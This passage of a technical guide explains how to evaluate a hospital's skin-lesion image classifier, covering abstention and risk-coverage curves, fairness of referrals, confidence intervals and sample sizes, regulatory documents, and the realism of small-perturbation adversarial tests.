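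This pattern can result from simple arithmetic. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 generated images have changed meaning and that the classifier labels all ten by what they now show. If it also misreads 5% of the other 990, there are about 60 apparent errors, of which 17% are faults in the test. A program that searches for errors will find even more of these bad images.

### Letting the classifier abstain

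The hospital's classifier can refer a case instead of answering. Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score reaches a threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define the two quantities that a tester needs:

coverage = images answered / all images

selective risk = errors among the answered images / images answered

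Suppose the classifier gets 30 of 200 images wrong when it has to answer them all.

| Confidence needed to answer | Images answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 30 | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 14 | 80% | 8.8% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 2 | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. In this example, a threshold of 0.70 removes more than half of the errors but requires 40 referrals. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 slightly increases the selective risk, because two of the errors have very high confidence. On ImageNet, an early system cited in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) answered 60% of the images, and the correct label was outside its top five guesses for 2% of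 those.

Researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. Traub and colleagues argue that this area gives too much weight to the most confident errors. With 200 images, an error on the most confident one adds about eight times as much to the area as an error on the 100th, because selective risk is averaged over very few images at the start of the curve. They instead plot the errors as a share of all images, as in the last column of the table. The area under that curve is the average risk of an undetected error, and an error on the most confident image adds only about twice as much to it as an error on the 100th. Switching to this measure substantially changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of six datasets.

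A single threshold can also refer some groups of patients far more often than others. *The Margin Knows the Background* tests for this kind of disparity on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, with a threshold meant to answer 80% of the images. When the score was the difference between the top two logits, the share of images that OpenAI's CLIP answered was 13.3 percentage points lower in the least-answered group than overall. Using the top logit alone cut this gap to 4.2 points but raised the selective risk by 2.3 points. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, using the top logit left the gap about the same and raised the risk in the worst setting by 5.4 points.

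Adding random noise to a confidence score would also even out the referrals, but it would make them less useful. A score that treats groups more evenly is an improvement only if it does better than added noise. The hospital should report coverage and selective risk for each skin tone and body site, because a low error rate for one group may only mean that the classifier referred nearly all of that group's difficult cases. The study does not report a group's error rate if the model answered fewer than 25 of that group's images.

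### How many images are enough

A score on 200 images is an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of images and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the classifier gets 170 of 200 images right, *p* is 0.85 and the interval is 79.4% to 89.3%. Halving its width would take about 800 images. Even no errors on 200 images is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

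Estimates from small groups are much less certain. If only 20 of the 200 clear images showed melanomas and the classifier found 18 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would be 70% to 97%. If 100 showed melanomas and it found 90, the interval would narrow to 83% to 94%, which is why half of the clear images should show melanomas.

Comparing two classifiers on separate sets of 200 images is even less precise. If one has a true accuracy of 85%, the other's must be as low as about 74% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both on the same images helps, because the comparison then depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the first gets 170 right and the second 160, with 15 images that only the first gets right and 5 that only the second does. A split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the two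 were equally accurate, so it is reasonable evidence of a difference, whereas the same scores on separate sets of images would not be.

Asking a vision-language model each question 16 times gives 3,200 answers about 200 images, but they aren't 3,200 independent pieces of evidence. If ρ is the correlation between answers about the same image and *m* is the number of answers per image, the effective number is

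nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.8, this is only 246. Repeated sampling measures how stable the answers are, but it can't replace new images.

A test that finds no difference also doesn't prove that there is none. In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026), 11 experts tried to tell real microscope images from generated ones and were right in 56 of 110 trials. The 95% interval, 41.7% to 60.1%, includes guessing but also a modest ability to tell them apart. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which supported the narrower claim that the experts were within 8.6 percentage points of chance. If the hospital wants to claim that ink marks don't matter, it should decide in advance how large an effect it could tolerate and test against that limit.

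### What official documents ask for

None of the main official documents sets a pass mark for a classifier like this one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide in 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities and by the stage at which they occur. The guide classes altering an image to cause a wrong label as an evasion attack. The hospital can use these categories to write its threat model, but must choose the budget itself.

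The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range. Randomised smoothing and the other certificates described earlier have a similar aim. Neither part specifies how robust a skin classifier must be.

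Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must also guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes, and the Act names adversarial examples among these. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The original Act listed medical devices among those products.

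### Are small-perturbation tests realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers would have to limit themselves to tiny changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. In the hospital's case, a dishonest clinic might want a false melanoma diagnosis to bill for surgery. It could alter the pixels in a photograph of a harmless mole, but it could also submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma, which no defence against small changes would detect.

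Software testers Riccio and Tonella note that such pixel patterns hardly ever occur in normal use unless a camera malfunctions, so they consider these tests more relevant to security than to ordinary reliability. Weissl and colleagues likewise argue that such changes rarely correspond to realistic failures. The hospital would learn little from a high robust accuracy about how its model handles blur, ink or unusual skin tones.

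The case for keeping the test is that its rules are exact, so other researchers can check a result and look for a stronger attack. That is how they discovered that so many defences didn't work. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call small perturbations a "toy" problem, but note that progress on it has been slow even after a decade. They argue that newer problems, such as stopping language models from producing harmful text, are less clearly defined and even harder to evaluate. Replacing the test with a more realistic but vaguer one could therefore make false claims of security harder to expose.

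Accuracy against small changes is also an upper limit on accuracy against stronger attackers, because someone who can make any change to a file can make a small one. A classifier that accepts image files from outsiders is therefore vulnerable if it does poorly on this test, and it may still be vulnerable to other changes if it does well.

If the classifier receives images only from a camera in the hospital's own clinic, an attacker can't easily alter the pixels directly, and marks on the skin are the more realistic threat. The hospital should give more weight to the image pairs that differ in one cue and treat the small-perturbation result as a description of how the network behaves. If patients or other clinics can upload files, the hospital should keep the small-perturbation test and add tests with substituted photographs and visibly edited images.
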